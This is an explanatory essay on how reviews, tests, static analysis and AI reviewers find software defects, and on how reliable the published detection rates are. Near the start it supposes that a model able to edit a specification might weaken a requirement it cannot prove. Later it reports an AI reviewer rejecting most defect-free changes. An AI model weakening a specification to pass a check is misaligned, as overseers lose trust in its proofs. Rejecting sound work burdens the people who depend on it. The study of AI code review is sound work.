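Checking a program against its specification doesn't reveal mistakes in the specification. If the library forgot the exemption for children, the computer would confirm that the program charges children exactly as specified. Reviewers in a Cleanroom meeting could also answer all the correctness questions and approve the mistake, but one of them might remember the exemption.

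A specification can also be true but incomplete. If it requires only that nobody pays a fee for a book returned within 14 days, a program that never charges anyone meets it, and the proof is easy. If the model can edit the specification, it may also weaken a requirement that it can't prove the program meets, so people should review the final version as well as the original.

The experiments on requirements give some idea of how often reviewers would catch such mistakes. With every reading method, the teams of professionals at Lucent found on average fewer than half of the known defects in documents written mostly in a formal notation. Reviewers might do much better with a specification for a single routine, which may be only a few lines long. A specification for a whole system would be more like the documents in those experiments.

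Reviewers can make the task easier by trying the specification on examples. They can ask what it requires when a child returns a book late, or whether a program that never charges anyone would satisfy it. Like a test, this reveals only problems in the cases someone thinks to try.

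## Combining reviews, static analysis and tests

Most organisations let programmers run their own code, which Cleanroom does not allow. They review the code, check it with automatic tools and test it several times before release. Cumulative removal efficiency is the share of all defects that these steps together remove before release. If developers remove 90 defects before release and users later report 10 more, the efficiency is 90 percent.

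One way to predict this figure is to combine the layers' separate detection rates. Suppose a review finds 60 percent of defects and testing finds 50 percent. Out of 100 defects, the review leaves 40. If testing finds half of those, 20 remain, and the two layers have removed 80 percent. For three layers with detection rates a, b and c, the formula is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c).

The formula assumes that the layers are independent, so each one finds the same share of the leftover defects as it would of the full set. If the leftover defects are harder to find than average, the formula overestimates how many defects the layers find together.

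### Capers Jones's figures

Capers Jones, a consultant who worked at IBM in the 1970s, published widely cited figures for both single layers and combinations. *Software Defect Removal Efficiency* (Jones, 2011) puts the average defect removal rate for US software at about 85 percent and the rate for the best projects at about 99 percent. The average includes mistakes in requirements and user manuals. The rate was 95 percent for coding defects alone and 77 percent for requirements.

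The table shows some of the rates for single activities. Regression testing repeats earlier tests to check that a change hasn't broken anything, and system testing covers the whole program.

| Activity | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal design inspection | 65% | 87% | 97% |
| Formal code inspection | 60% | 85% | 96% |
| Static analysis | 65% | 85% | 95% |
| Informal peer review | 35% | 50% | 60% |
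| Unit testing by hand | 15% | 38% | 50% |
| Function testing | 33% | 40% | 55% |
| Regression testing | 35% | 35% | 45% |
| System testing | 27% | 42% | 55% |

The lowest rate for code inspections is twice the 30 percent median in Wagner's survey, though Wagner included much less formal kinds of reading.

Jones used two worked examples to show how well combinations can work. In the first, an imaginary program with 5,000 defects goes through the four kinds of testing in the table. At the average rates, the formula for independent layers predicts that testing removes 86 percent of the defects. Jones also assumed that 7 percent of repairs introduce a new defect, and arrived at 85.32 percent.

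Jones made two mistakes in that calculation. After three of the tests, he subtracted the new defects from the number remaining instead of adding them, and after the other he ignored them. For the final percentage, he compared the defects delivered to customers with the defects removed instead of with the total. Correcting both mistakes gives 84 percent, close to Jones's result, but raises the number of defects delivered to customers from 613 to about 835.

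The second example adds inspections that find 85 percent of the defects, and reaches a total of 98.33 percent. It also raises the detection rate of every later test by 4 or 5 percentage points, which Jones attributed to the inspections and a more disciplined development method. Inspections could lead to better tests, for example by clarifying the specification. But inspectors tend to remove the easier defects, which should lower the detection rate of later tests.

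Neither percentage was measured on a real combination, although the first is easy to mistake for a measurement because it closely matches Jones's US average.

### How far the data can be trusted

Jones's figures came mainly from clients of the consultancy Software Productivity Research, starting in 1984. The 2011 averages drew on more than 13,000 projects. Jones stopped counting customers' reports 90 days after release, and noted that another benchmarking group stopped after 30 days and so got higher rates.

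Even 90 days can be far too short a period for counting escaped defects. DevelopSense's *Facts and Figures in Software Engineering Research (Part 2)*, a critical blog post, describes a company that counted them for six months after release. Its large corporate customers took 18 months to two years to install an update everywhere, so most of their reports came after the count had ended.

The main criticism is that outsiders can't check the figures, because Jones published averages with little explanation of how he derived them. DevelopSense compared slides from Jones's talks between 2000 and 2013 and found that none of the US averages had changed. The talks presented the figures as current, even though programming had changed a great deal in those years.

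The number of projects is also puzzling. As DevelopSense points out, the talks described 50 to 75 new projects a month, but the total rose from 12,000 in 2002 to only 13,500 in 2013, or about 11 a month. Jones may have discarded older projects, but he didn't mention this in the slides. The Azure DevOps Podcast (2021) put the total at over 20,000.

*Applied Software Measurement*, a post on the blog The Shape of Code about one of Jones's books, argues that many of the book's tables contain calculated numbers instead of measurements. One table covers defects in ten versions of a telephone switching system, each in a different programming language. The table lists exactly 20 coding defects per thousand lines for every version. Real counts would vary, and the book says that two of the versions were only modelled.

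Jones's own publications don't always agree either. *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods* (2012) says that most forms of testing find less than 35 percent of defects, but every form of testing in the 2011 article averages at least 35 percent. The 2011 figures for regression testing are also practically impossible, because the average equals the minimum even though some results were higher.

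Jones admitted in a 1997 book that data of this kind is "clearly biased", since very few companies track defects precisely enough. The publisher's description of his *Software Development Patterns and Antipatterns* (2021) still lists removal efficiency below 85 percent on large systems as a chronic problem. That figure may be right, but Jones's percentages are better treated as an experienced consultant's estimates than as measurements.

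### Easy and hard defects

The independence formula would be unreliable even with perfect data for each layer. Suppose a program has 50 easy defects and 50 hard ones. Each of three layers has a 90 percent chance of finding any easy defect that reaches it and a 10 percent chance of finding any hard one. On its own, each layer would find an average of 50 percent of the defects. The table shows what the layers find on average when they work one after another.

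| Layer | Easy defects found | Hard defects found | Share of remaining defects found | Total found so far | Total if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45 | 5 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Second | 4.5 | 4.5 | 18% | 59 | 75 |
| Third | 0.45 | 4.05 | 11% | 63.5 | 87.5 |

The second layer is as good as the first, but 45 of the 50 defects that reach it are hard to find. Together, the three layers find 63.5 percent of the defects, while the formula predicts 87.5 percent.

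Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) worked out the general rule in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. They gave each technique a difficulty function, which gives the probability that it will miss each defect. In the example, this probability is 0.1 for the easy defects and 0.9 for the hard ones, with an average of 0.5.

Two uses of the technique both miss an easy defect with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and a hard one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. On average they miss 41 percent of the defects, not the 25 percent that the formula predicts. The difference is the variance of the difficulty function, which measures how much the difficulty varies between defects:

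share missed by both = (average miss rate)² + variance
0.41 = 0.25 + 0.16

The variance can't be negative, so using the same technique twice never does better on average than the independence formula predicts. It matches the prediction only if every defect is equally hard to find. This applies even if the two reviewers never communicate, because the shortfall comes from some defects being harder to find than others.

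For two different techniques, A and B, the covariance of their difficulty functions replaces the variance:

share missed by both = A's average miss rate × B's average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive if the defects that are hard for one technique tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the pair misses fewer defects than the formula for independent layers predicts. If technique B in the example finds 90 percent of the hard defects and 10 percent of the easy ones, the covariance is −0.16, and A and B together miss 9 percent of the defects.

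### Code checkers and testers on railway software

Littlewood and colleagues applied this to an experiment on simulated railway signalling programs. The organisers trained computer science students either to check code by reading it or to test it. Two programs each contained eight planted faults, based on faults found at signalling companies. The analysis included 27 checkers and 36 testers.

Some faults were much harder to find for one group than for the other. In the second program, 94 percent of the testers missed a fault that only 15 percent of the checkers missed. Another fault escaped 81 percent of the checkers, compared with 28 percent of the testers.

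The researchers used the miss rates for each fault to calculate how many faults different pairs would miss on average.

| Pair | Missed in first program | Missed in second program |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One checker and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, by the independence formula | 19.4% | 21.7% |

A checker and a tester together did better than two checkers on both programs, even though checkers did better than testers individually. The independence formula slightly overestimated how well the mixed pair would do on the first program, but underestimated it on the second, because the faults that were hard for checkers were often easy for testers.

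The researchers calculated these results and didn't observe real pairs at work. The experiment also used only faults that either method could in principle detect. Real software also contains faults that only one method can detect, such as a confusing variable name that doesn't affect how the program runs, so combining methods might help more in practice.

The researchers also proved that if two different techniques leave equal shares of defects when each is used twice, using each once leaves fewer. With more techniques that are equally good in this sense, spreading the work as evenly as possible is best. This rule doesn't apply when one technique is much stronger. If one finds 90 percent of every kind of defect and another finds 20 percent, using the stronger one twice leaves 1 percent of defects, while using each once leaves 8 percent.

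### How much techniques overlap

A rough calculation from the miss rates in Basili and Selby's experiment suggests that a reader and a functional tester working independently would together miss about 28 percent of defects of the four main types. Two readers would also miss about 28 percent. Readers did better on interface defects and functional testers on control defects, but these strengths make little difference here because interface and data defects are hard for both methods and computation defects are fairly easy for both.

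This calculation probably understates the benefit of mixing them, because it treats all defects of one type as equally hard to find. When Littlewood and colleagues made the same simplification with the railway data, the estimated share of defects missed by two checkers of the same kind fell from 24 to 21 percent, while the estimate for a mixed pair stayed at 19 percent.

*An Empirical Study on Software Error Detection* (So, Lim and colleagues) compared inspections with two automatic techniques, voting and instrumentation, that earlier researchers had used on the same four programs. The programs were 573 to 906 lines long, and different programmers had written them to the same specification. In voting, a computer runs several versions of a program on the same input and reports when their outputs differ. In instrumentation, programmers add checks that report suspicious results while the code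 runs.

Voting and instrumentation each found 11 faults, and three inspection teams together found 14. The inspectors found 10 of the faults that voting found and 9 of those that instrumentation found. Adding voting to the inspections would therefore have found only one more fault, and adding instrumentation only two more.

Of the three two-person inspection teams, one found 13 of the 16 known faults, and the others found 7 and 2. Together they found 14, so the two weaker teams added only one fault that the best team had missed. That fault was valuable to find because more than a million random tests had missed it, and so had three people who read the code for the instrumentation experiment.

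Earlier studies found less overlap. In the original comparison, by Leveson and others, voting and instrumentation detected equal numbers of errors but different kinds, according to So and colleagues. Shimeall compared functional testing, voting, instrumentation, code reading and an automatic analysis of how data moves through a program. Functional testing and voting found the most errors, and each technique tended to find largely different types.

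These results don't support a standard figure for how much two techniques overlap. The overlap depends on which defects a program contains and how skilled the people are, so a team can't tell the amount from the choice of techniques alone.

### Static analysis

Static analysis tools examine code without running it. Many look for patterns that often indicate a mistake, such as opening a database connection and never closing it. Others enforce a coding style or trace how values move through the code. The tools can check an entire program quickly, but someone has to decide which warnings point to real problems.

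Wagner reported in the 2006 survey that three tools for Java programs found 81 percent of the known defects, but only 22 percent of the most severe defects and 20 percent of the second most severe. About 66 percent of their warnings were false alarms. In another study in the survey, one kind of static analysis found 2 of 28 faults and a second kind found 4.

The Java figures come from a study that used tools available in 2005 on five programs, mostly from a German telecommunications company. *Comparing Bug Finding Tools with Reviews and Tests* (Wagner, Jürjens and colleagues, 2017) gives slightly different rates for the same work, with 76 percent overall and 22 and 15 percent for the two most severe categories.

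The high overall rate is mostly due to minor problems. Of the 585 defects the tools found, 501 only made the code harder to maintain, such as unused variables. The total defect count also favours the tools, because it includes only defects that the tools, reviewers or testers found. The tools and tests covered all five programs, about 123,000 lines, but the reviewers read only the smallest, which had just over 3,000 lines. They found 152 defects there, or roughly 50 per thousand lines, compared with fewer than 5 per thousand for the tools across all the programs.

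| Severity | Tools | Review | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes the program | 8 | 13 | 16 |
| Gives a wrong result | 4 | 13 | 9 |
| Handles errors badly | 40 | 0 | 7 |
| Poor structure, may slow the program | 32 | 14 | 0 |
| Hard to maintain | 501 | 112 | 0 |

The false-alarm figure depends heavily on one tool, QJ Pro, which produced 900 of the 1,277 false alarms, 689 of them from a single rule about ignored results. Without QJ Pro, about 38 percent of the warnings would have been false alarms.

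The tools and the tests found no defects in common, but this is limited evidence that they complement each other. Tests can't reveal code that is merely hard to maintain, and these tests found only 32 defects in total. Wagner and colleagues thought the programs might have been too mature for testing to find much.

The tools overlapped more with the review. In the program that people reviewed, the reviewers found every type of defect that the tools found. The tools were more thorough with simple patterns and found seven unused variables, while the reviewers found one. But the reviewers found eight unnecessary conditions and the tools only one, because recognising the others required understanding what the program did.

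More recent work has used records from development projects. The Software Engineering Institute (2018) used a planning model to compare defect density with and without static analysis, so its result is weaker evidence than an experiment in which similar teams work with and without the tools. Related research found that developers removed defects at a higher rate with static analysis tools than with other techniques, and that using the tools early reduced both the final number of defects and the total work.

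### What another layer adds

A new layer is worth what it finds among the defects that the others miss. The calculation is

new total = old total + (1 − old total) × share of remaining defects found.

Suppose existing reviews and tests remove 85 percent of defects. One new tool finds 80 percent of all defects when used alone, but only 10 percent of those the reviews and tests miss. A second tool finds only 30 percent of all defects alone, but half of those the reviews and tests miss. Adding the first tool raises the total removed to 86.5 percent, while adding the second raises it to 92.5 percent, so the second is the better addition even though it finds fewer defects alone.

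A team could estimate this before adding a layer by collecting defects that got past its existing checks, restoring the code as it was before the repairs, and counting how many of the defects the new layer detects. The layer could be another reviewer, a static analysis tool or an AI reviewer. The team would also need to include correct code to count false alarms.

A layer of checking that finds no new defects can still be useful if it saves work elsewhere. Wagner and colleagues suggested running static analysis tools before a review so that people don't spend time on defects a computer can find. But two thirds of the tools' warnings were false, so sorting through them might take more time than the tools save.

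Adding a layer can also change how people use the existing ones. NASA's Cleanroom developers spent far more of their effort reading code when they couldn't run it, so reviewers who expect a tool to catch their mistakes may read less carefully. A team that adds a layer should therefore check whether fewer defects reach users, as well as count the defects the layer finds.

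## People reviewing model-written code

OpenAI trains its models partly on contractors' ratings of the models' answers, so if contractors overlook a bug, the training can reward buggy code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to point out bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and compared its reviews with the contractors' own.

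### Contractors and AI critics at OpenAI

Contractors made the answer key by taking Python code from ChatGPT's answers, adding a subtle bug and writing a description of it. In one example, they altered code that created several separate lists so that it created several references to the same list. A change made through one reference would then appear in all of them.

Other contractors from the same pool then reviewed the altered code. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They took a median of about 50 minutes per item and could run the code and consult manuals. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT reviewed the same code. Another group of contractors read the description of the planted bug and judged whether each review mentioned it, without knowing who had written the review.

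Both models caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. The paper shows the three detection rates in a bar chart without printing the numbers, so it is better evidence for the ranking than for a precise human rate.

McAleese and colleagues gave three reasons for the contractors' lower rate. They thought the most important was that the contractors made fewer comments than the models. The contractors also sometimes didn't know the software libraries that the code used, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot. A reviewer who makes more comments is more likely to mention any particular bug, but also more likely to raise false alarms. The models' reviews included many more invented bugs and trivial complaints than the contractors' did, so part of the models' advantage may come from a lower threshold for reporting a possible bug.

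### Planted bugs and bugs that someone had already caught

The researchers also used a second set of bugs, which ChatGPT had made itself. Each came from an answer for which a contractor had given a low rating and a clear description of the problem. These bugs were more natural than the planted ones, but less severe and easier to find.

The planted bugs were harder partly because the contractors could try each one on an AI critic and were asked to replace it with a trickier one if the critic caught it in all three attempts. The researchers didn't enforce this rule strictly, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

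The second set was easier because a person had already found every bug in it. Suppose some code contains 50 easy bugs, which any reader has an 80 percent chance of finding, and 50 hard ones, which any reader has a 20 percent chance of finding. On average, a first reader will find 40 easy bugs and 10 hard ones, for a detection rate of 50 percent. If a second reader's answer key contains only those 50 bugs, the second reader will find

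40 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 34,

or 68 percent. The second reader is no better than the first, but the hard bugs have mostly dropped out of the denominator.

A detection rate based on the second set would therefore be too high as a baseline for ChatGPT's natural bugs. The true rate could even be lower than the rate for the planted bugs. In the study, planted bugs were harder to find than the natural bugs people had noticed, but the natural bugs that nobody noticed could be harder still.

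Both sets were also mostly short pieces of code. Reviewers didn't have to look through other files, and the researchers didn't study bugs that spanned many lines.

### What the contractors gained from CriticGPT

Some contractors started with a review by CriticGPT, which they could edit, and wrote more comprehensive reviews than they did alone. Other contractors compared assisted and unassisted reviews of ChatGPT's naturally occurring bugs. Overall, they preferred the assisted reviews about 60 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no preference.

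The assisted contractors' reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. In this experiment, the contractors improved CriticGPT's reviews mostly by deleting comments, which they did often. They added their own comments less often.

In an earlier OpenAI experiment, from 2022, people evaluated text summaries that others had written to be subtly misleading. The evaluators found the intended flaw 27 percent of the time on their own and 45 percent of the time with critiques from a model.

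McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem and a person checked the answer with its critique, the person found a substantial flaw in 24 percent of cases. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6 percent received similarly low ratings. The 24 percent applies only to answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, so the comparison may exaggerate how much its critiques helped people notice flaws.

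The critiques did not significantly help contractors on hard competition problems. The contractors saw one correct and one faulty program and had 20 minutes to decide which was which without running them. The researchers had generated many programs to find a correct one for each problem, but hadn't given the critic similar computing power. OpenAI later wrote that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use.

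### Developers who start from an AI review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how seeing an AI review first affects the reviews professional developers write. The 29 developers wrote 72 reviews of Python or Java programs of 75 to 528 lines, in which the researchers had planted 48 issues. Most of the issues made the code harder to maintain, and roughly a fifth to a third made it behave wrongly. The experiment is about AI comments rather than AI code, because the programs weren't written by a model.

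Developers did a third of the reviews from scratch and started another third from a review by ChatGPT, which used GPT-4 at the time. The remaining third started from a review that the researchers had written to cover every planted issue. The researchers had ChatGPT rephrase this review and told the developers it was automatically generated.

| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
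|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| Issues reported, planted or not (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that the reviewers commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review (median) | 37 | 42 | 50 |
| Confidence from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42 percent of the planted issues on average, and developers working alone found about half. If the two had found issues independently and the developers had kept every correct ChatGPT comment, their combined reviews would have contained about 71 percent (1 − 0.58 × 0.50). Developers who received ChatGPT's review found 50 percent, so they added very little to it.

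Developers who worked alone commented on many different parts of the programs, while those with an AI review concentrated on the lines it mentioned, which may explain this result. A second reviewer would also be less useful if both people started from the same AI review, because they would be likely to miss the same defects.

The developers kept an average of 89 percent of the issues that ChatGPT raised. They considered these issues valid, but some may not have been. Two other developers rated the severity of the issues. On average, they rated the planted issues most severe and ChatGPT's extra issues least severe, slightly below the extra issues that people had found without help. The two raters agreed only modestly, but their ratings fit the main result that the AI reviews led developers to report more low-severity issues and no more high-severity ones.

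The AI reviews also saved no time. The table shows that reviewers took longer with them, though the differences aren't statistically significant. Even a complete and correct AI review took time to read and check.

The experiment had only 24 reviews of each kind, too few to rule out a sizeable effect on detection. If an unaided developer has a 50 percent chance of finding an issue, the 95 percent confidence interval for that chance with ChatGPT's review runs from about 33 to 66 percent.

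### Newer models and the order of the reviews

The result might be different with a better AI reviewer. Developers who received the complete review kept almost everything in it, so their detection rate rose to match the review's. Current models find many more bugs than GPT-4 did in 2024. The best model tested in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found 72 percent of a set of known bugs. A developer who accepted such a review would do better than the developers who worked alone in 2024, at least on similar bugs.

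Accepting every comment is risky when some may be wrong. The complete review contained no false alarms, so the experiment can't show whether developers would have rejected a convincing but wrong comment. Yang and colleagues cite a study of 4,335 pull requests at a company where developers acted on many automated comments but complained that some were faulty or irrelevant. Pull requests there also took longer to close on average.

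Yang and colleagues' set of 1,000 open-source bugs can't be used to estimate how many bugs human reviewers catch. People caught half of these bugs before the code was merged and half afterwards, but that is because the researchers chose 500 of each kind.

Tufano and colleagues recommended showing the AI review only after a person has finished their own. That should preserve the person's independent search, although the experiment didn't test it. Developers may not like this order. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025), ten people at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company, reviewed one pull request with an AI summary and comments provided at the start, and another with an assistant that only answered questions. They generally preferred to have the AI's review first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. That preference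 may not reflect which way works better, because the researchers didn't measure how many defects people found either way. The professionals in Basili and Selby's study preferred a method that worked less well for them.

### Code with an AI label

Reviewers may also read code differently after learning that a model wrote it. To separate this effect from differences in the code itself, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, used only code that people had written before AI coding tools became common. They labelled some passages as AI-generated and included the supposed prompt. Thirty-two practitioners from 20 organisations each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines while a device tracked their eyes. Every passage carried the label for some reviewers and not for others.

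Reviewers looked at labelled passages for longer. They spent about 5 extra seconds on a six-line passage that otherwise took 15, and about 15 extra seconds, or 60 percent more time, on a more complex 25-line passage. The label made almost no difference for very short passages.

The researchers also measured how far participants' eyes jumped between resting points. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming. The label didn't change the length of the jumps, even though many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly. Khojah and colleagues concluded that reviewers had spent more time on the code without examining it more thoroughly.

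This is an indirect measure of thoroughness. Someone who stops to work out whether "14 days or more" is correct may make the same eye movements as someone who is just reading slowly. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't score how many the participants found, and told them that they wouldn't assess performance. The extra time could have helped participants find faults, and an earlier study the researchers cite found that people who looked at buggy code for longer found more bugs. But people may look at a line for longer because they have already noticed something wrong.

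Twelve of the 32 reviewers said they applied different criteria to the labelled code. Those who trusted AI more tended to check its style and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked its logic. One participant said strangely complex code from a person probably had a reason behind it, but the same code from an AI would look suspicious. A label could therefore help reviewers who would otherwise give an author the benefit of the doubt.

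Fourteen participants used the prompt in their reviews. Some treated it as a requirement and went back and forth between it and the code to check that they matched. Others read it as an explanation of the code. Treating the prompt as a requirement gives the reviewer something like a specification, though a short prompt leaves out a lot.

Participants had no tests to consult. Khojah and colleagues cite another eye-tracking study, by Bertram and others, in which reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they believed a machine had written the change. This is reasonable if the tests are good, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that AI-written tests are worse at detecting faults than human-written ones, even when they run and pass. If a model wrongly treats day 14 as the first day the library charges a fee, it may write both the wrong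 code and a test that expects that fee.

Outside the laboratory, AI-written code may get less attention from reviewers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by someone other than the author was typically about 8 percentage points lower when there were signs of AI use. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36 percent as many comments per thousand lines on these pull requests as they had on pull requests in early 2024. The rate for other pull requests also fell, to 46 percent of the early 2024 level.

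The decline in comments is a reason to doubt that reviewers on working projects spend as long on AI code as the participants did in the eye-tracking experiment. It doesn't necessarily mean that they miss more defects, because most comments are about other things, and automatic reviewers may now handle some of those.

### Defects in human and model code

A detection rate also depends on which defects the code contains. For *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori took about 507,000 short functions that people had written for public projects and had three models write their own versions from the original descriptions. They then ran static analysis tools on both the human and model versions. The table shows the share of functions with at least one warning.

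| Who wrote the code | Python, quality warning | Python, security warning | Java, quality warning | Java, security warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 5.6% | 34% | 3.0% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 39% | 8.0% | 35% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 61% | 8.0% | 70% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62% | 5.7% | 27% | 6.1% |

Neither people nor any one model did best throughout, but every model's code drew at least as many security warnings as human code, and in Java more than twice as many. Human code drew more quality warnings about complicated logic and error handling. The models' code was simpler and more repetitive, and often contained inputs or variables it never used.

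An unused input can be a sign of a missing feature, though it may also be a harmless leftover. For example, a function for calculating library fees might receive the number of days and whether the borrower is a child, but use only the number of days. A tool will report the second input as unused, and a reviewer who asks why it is there may discover that the exemption for children is missing.

These warnings aren't a count of real defects. Nearly half of those in the human Python code came from a single rule against using parts of a program marked as internal, and programmers often break that rule deliberately. The tools also miss many real mistakes, because they have no information about what the program is for. For example, they wouldn't flag "14 days or more".

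The comparison may also favor the human functions, because they came from popular projects where other people may have reviewed and corrected them, while the models' functions were first attempts. The models are also old (the ChatGPT code dates from April 2023), so the percentages are a poor guide to what current models write.

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) covers a wider range of studies. The bugs they reported most often were functional ones, where the code does the wrong thing, and stability problems. The survey attributes a substantial share of the bugs to hallucination, in which a model makes something up, such as a library function that doesn't exist. Running the program usually exposes invented functions as soon as they're called, so reviewers don't need to look for them. A real function that doesn't behave the way the code requires is harder to catch.

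### Which older detection rates still apply

Basili and Selby's defect categories don't match Cotroneo and colleagues', so we can't combine the first study's detection rates for each type of defect with the second's mix of defects in model-written code. For example, both studies have an "interface" category. For Basili and Selby it meant a wrong assumption about another part of the program, while most of Cotroneo and colleagues' interface warnings for human Python code came from the rule about internal parts.

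A different mix of defect types might not much change the share of defects that reviewers find. The readers' detection rates for the four main types average 50 percent when weighted by how common each type was in Basili and Selby's programs. If half of the computation defects had been interface defects instead, the average would have been 47 percent. It matters more whether reviewers still find the same share of each type when a model has written the code.

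Reviewers can probably find computation and control defects in small model-written programs if they have a full specification and use stepwise abstraction, which doesn't depend on knowing who wrote the code. Reviewers who skim for anything that looks wrong are likely to do worse, because faulty code from a model can look conventional. Mahmud gave a similar reason for AI reviewers missing more machine-made bugs than mutants.

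In the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues, how often reviewers found vulnerabilities depended heavily on whether the researchers had told them to look for security flaws. Code from all three models drew more security warnings than code written by people, so it makes sense to give that instruction routinely to reviewers of AI-written code.

Interface defects and omissions are harder to judge. A reviewer with a one-line prompt and a change to a large system lacks the advantages Basili and Selby's readers had, whoever wrote the code. If the model also uses a library the reviewer doesn't know, as happened to some of OpenAI's contractors, the reviewer may not recognise a wrong assumption about it.

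Some of the older figures apply less well than others to code with no human author. Fagan's inspection teams included the program's authors, so the 82 percent from Aetna reflects whatever the team learned from them. Basili and Selby's readers had no author to question, so their rates are the better starting point for code whose author can't explain it.

Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that AI also removes a check on understanding. When programmers change unfamiliar code by hand, the change probably won't work unless they understand the code. But someone who approves a working change from an AI can wrongly believe they understand it, and nothing will correct them. He adds that people tend to overestimate how well they can explain mechanisms and to trust automated systems too readily. His evidence comes from psychology and other kinds of automation,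 not from measured code reviews.

People reviewing a colleague's code can fool themselves in the same way, but the colleague had to understand the code well enough to write it and can answer questions about it. When a model writes the code, the reviewer may be the only person who tries to understand it. The reviewer can ask the model for an explanation. Explanations helped people judge plans in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, but a model's explanation may contain the same mistake as its code.

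## AI reviewers tested with planted defects

Researchers can also test AI reviewers by planting defects. Reviews by a model are cheap enough that researchers can add dozens of defect-free changes to measure false alarms, which few of the experiments with people did.

### A reviewer for astronomy software

*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (Zhou, 2026) describes AI agents that analyse data from an X-ray satellite and write the programs they need. Automatic checks first run each new program's tests and search for signs of made-up data. An AI reviewer then compares the program with the instructions that the coding agent received.

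To test these safeguards, Zhou planted 65 defects in copies of the software and prepared 69 changes with no planted defect. The defects included invented values, an angle with the wrong sign and tests that could never fail. The reviewer was GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

| | Planted defects | Clean changes |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 65 | 69 |
| Automatic checks stopped | 18 | 0 |
| AI reviewer rejected | 46 | 40 |
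| Got through | 1 | 29 |

The reviewer rejected 46 of the 47 defects that reached it (98 percent), but also 58 percent of the clean changes. Zhou had a model read the reasons for the 46 defect rejections, and in 44 of them the reviewer had named the planted defect.

Most objections to clean changes concerned incomplete tests, and many were fair, since "clean" meant only that Zhou hadn't planted a defect. Even so, the rejections would be a burden if a person had to deal with each one. If 10 of every 100 changes had a serious defect, a reviewer with these rates would reject about 10 of those and 52 of the other 90, so only one rejection in six would involve a serious defect.

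Zhou also tried seven other models as the reviewer. Each of the eight caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects and rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 clean changes. The three GPT models caught the most defects and rejected the most clean changes. Zhou chose GPT-5.6 Sol because it caught the most defects, even though each false rejection required another review and used up one of the coding agent's limited attempts.

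The AI reviewer's 98 percent detection rate is far above the human rates in earlier experiments, but the task was different. The AI reviewer had detailed instructions to check the code against, and Zhou had planted the defects. Eleven of the 47 defects came from objections the AI reviewer had raised in earlier work, so they were probably easy for it. This had little effect on the result, because it also caught 35 of the other 36.

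The reviewer wasn't consistent either. It rejected the one defect it had missed when Zhou submitted the same change again in later runs.

### Rules that the code doesn't reveal

Zietsman (2026) tested AI reviewers on bugs that are bugs only because of a convention in a particular field. For example, if a library charges late fees only for days when it is open, a program that counts every day would look correct to a reviewer who didn't know this.

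Three experiments each used five short functions with one planted bug per function. A model reviewed each function five times without a specification. In the first experiment the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a wrong leap-year rule, and Claude found all of them every time.

In the second experiment, Claude found three of the five convention bugs in all five reviews, a fourth in four reviews, and the fifth in none. The three easy ones left clues in the code, such as a fixed 365-day year in an insurance calculation. The missed bug was in a function that estimated an interest rate between two known ones. The function drew a straight line between them, but the convention in bond markets is to use a logarithmic scale. In all five reviews, Claude raised an unrelated concern about sorting and called the function correct.

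Zietsman had to run this experiment twice. The first time, the description at the top of each function stated the convention, so Claude could compare the code with it. Zietsman realised that these descriptions were acting as specifications and replaced them with neutral ones.

The third experiment used new bugs and four AI reviewers. The table shows how many of five reviews found each bug.

| Rule that the code broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
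|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| When the gas industry's day begins | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Which medical codes can be a main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity charges | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

One planted bug swapped the required fuel reserves, which are 30 minutes for jets and 45 minutes for piston aircraft. In all five reviews, Claude stated the swapped figures as the official rule. A person who relied on one of these reviews would be worse off than with no review, because it would give them a false reason to trust the code.

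Small clues in the code can also greatly affect whether an AI reviewer finds a defect. Amazon Q found the gas bug in all five reviews when the code included an unused line that hinted at it, but in only two after Zietsman removed that line.

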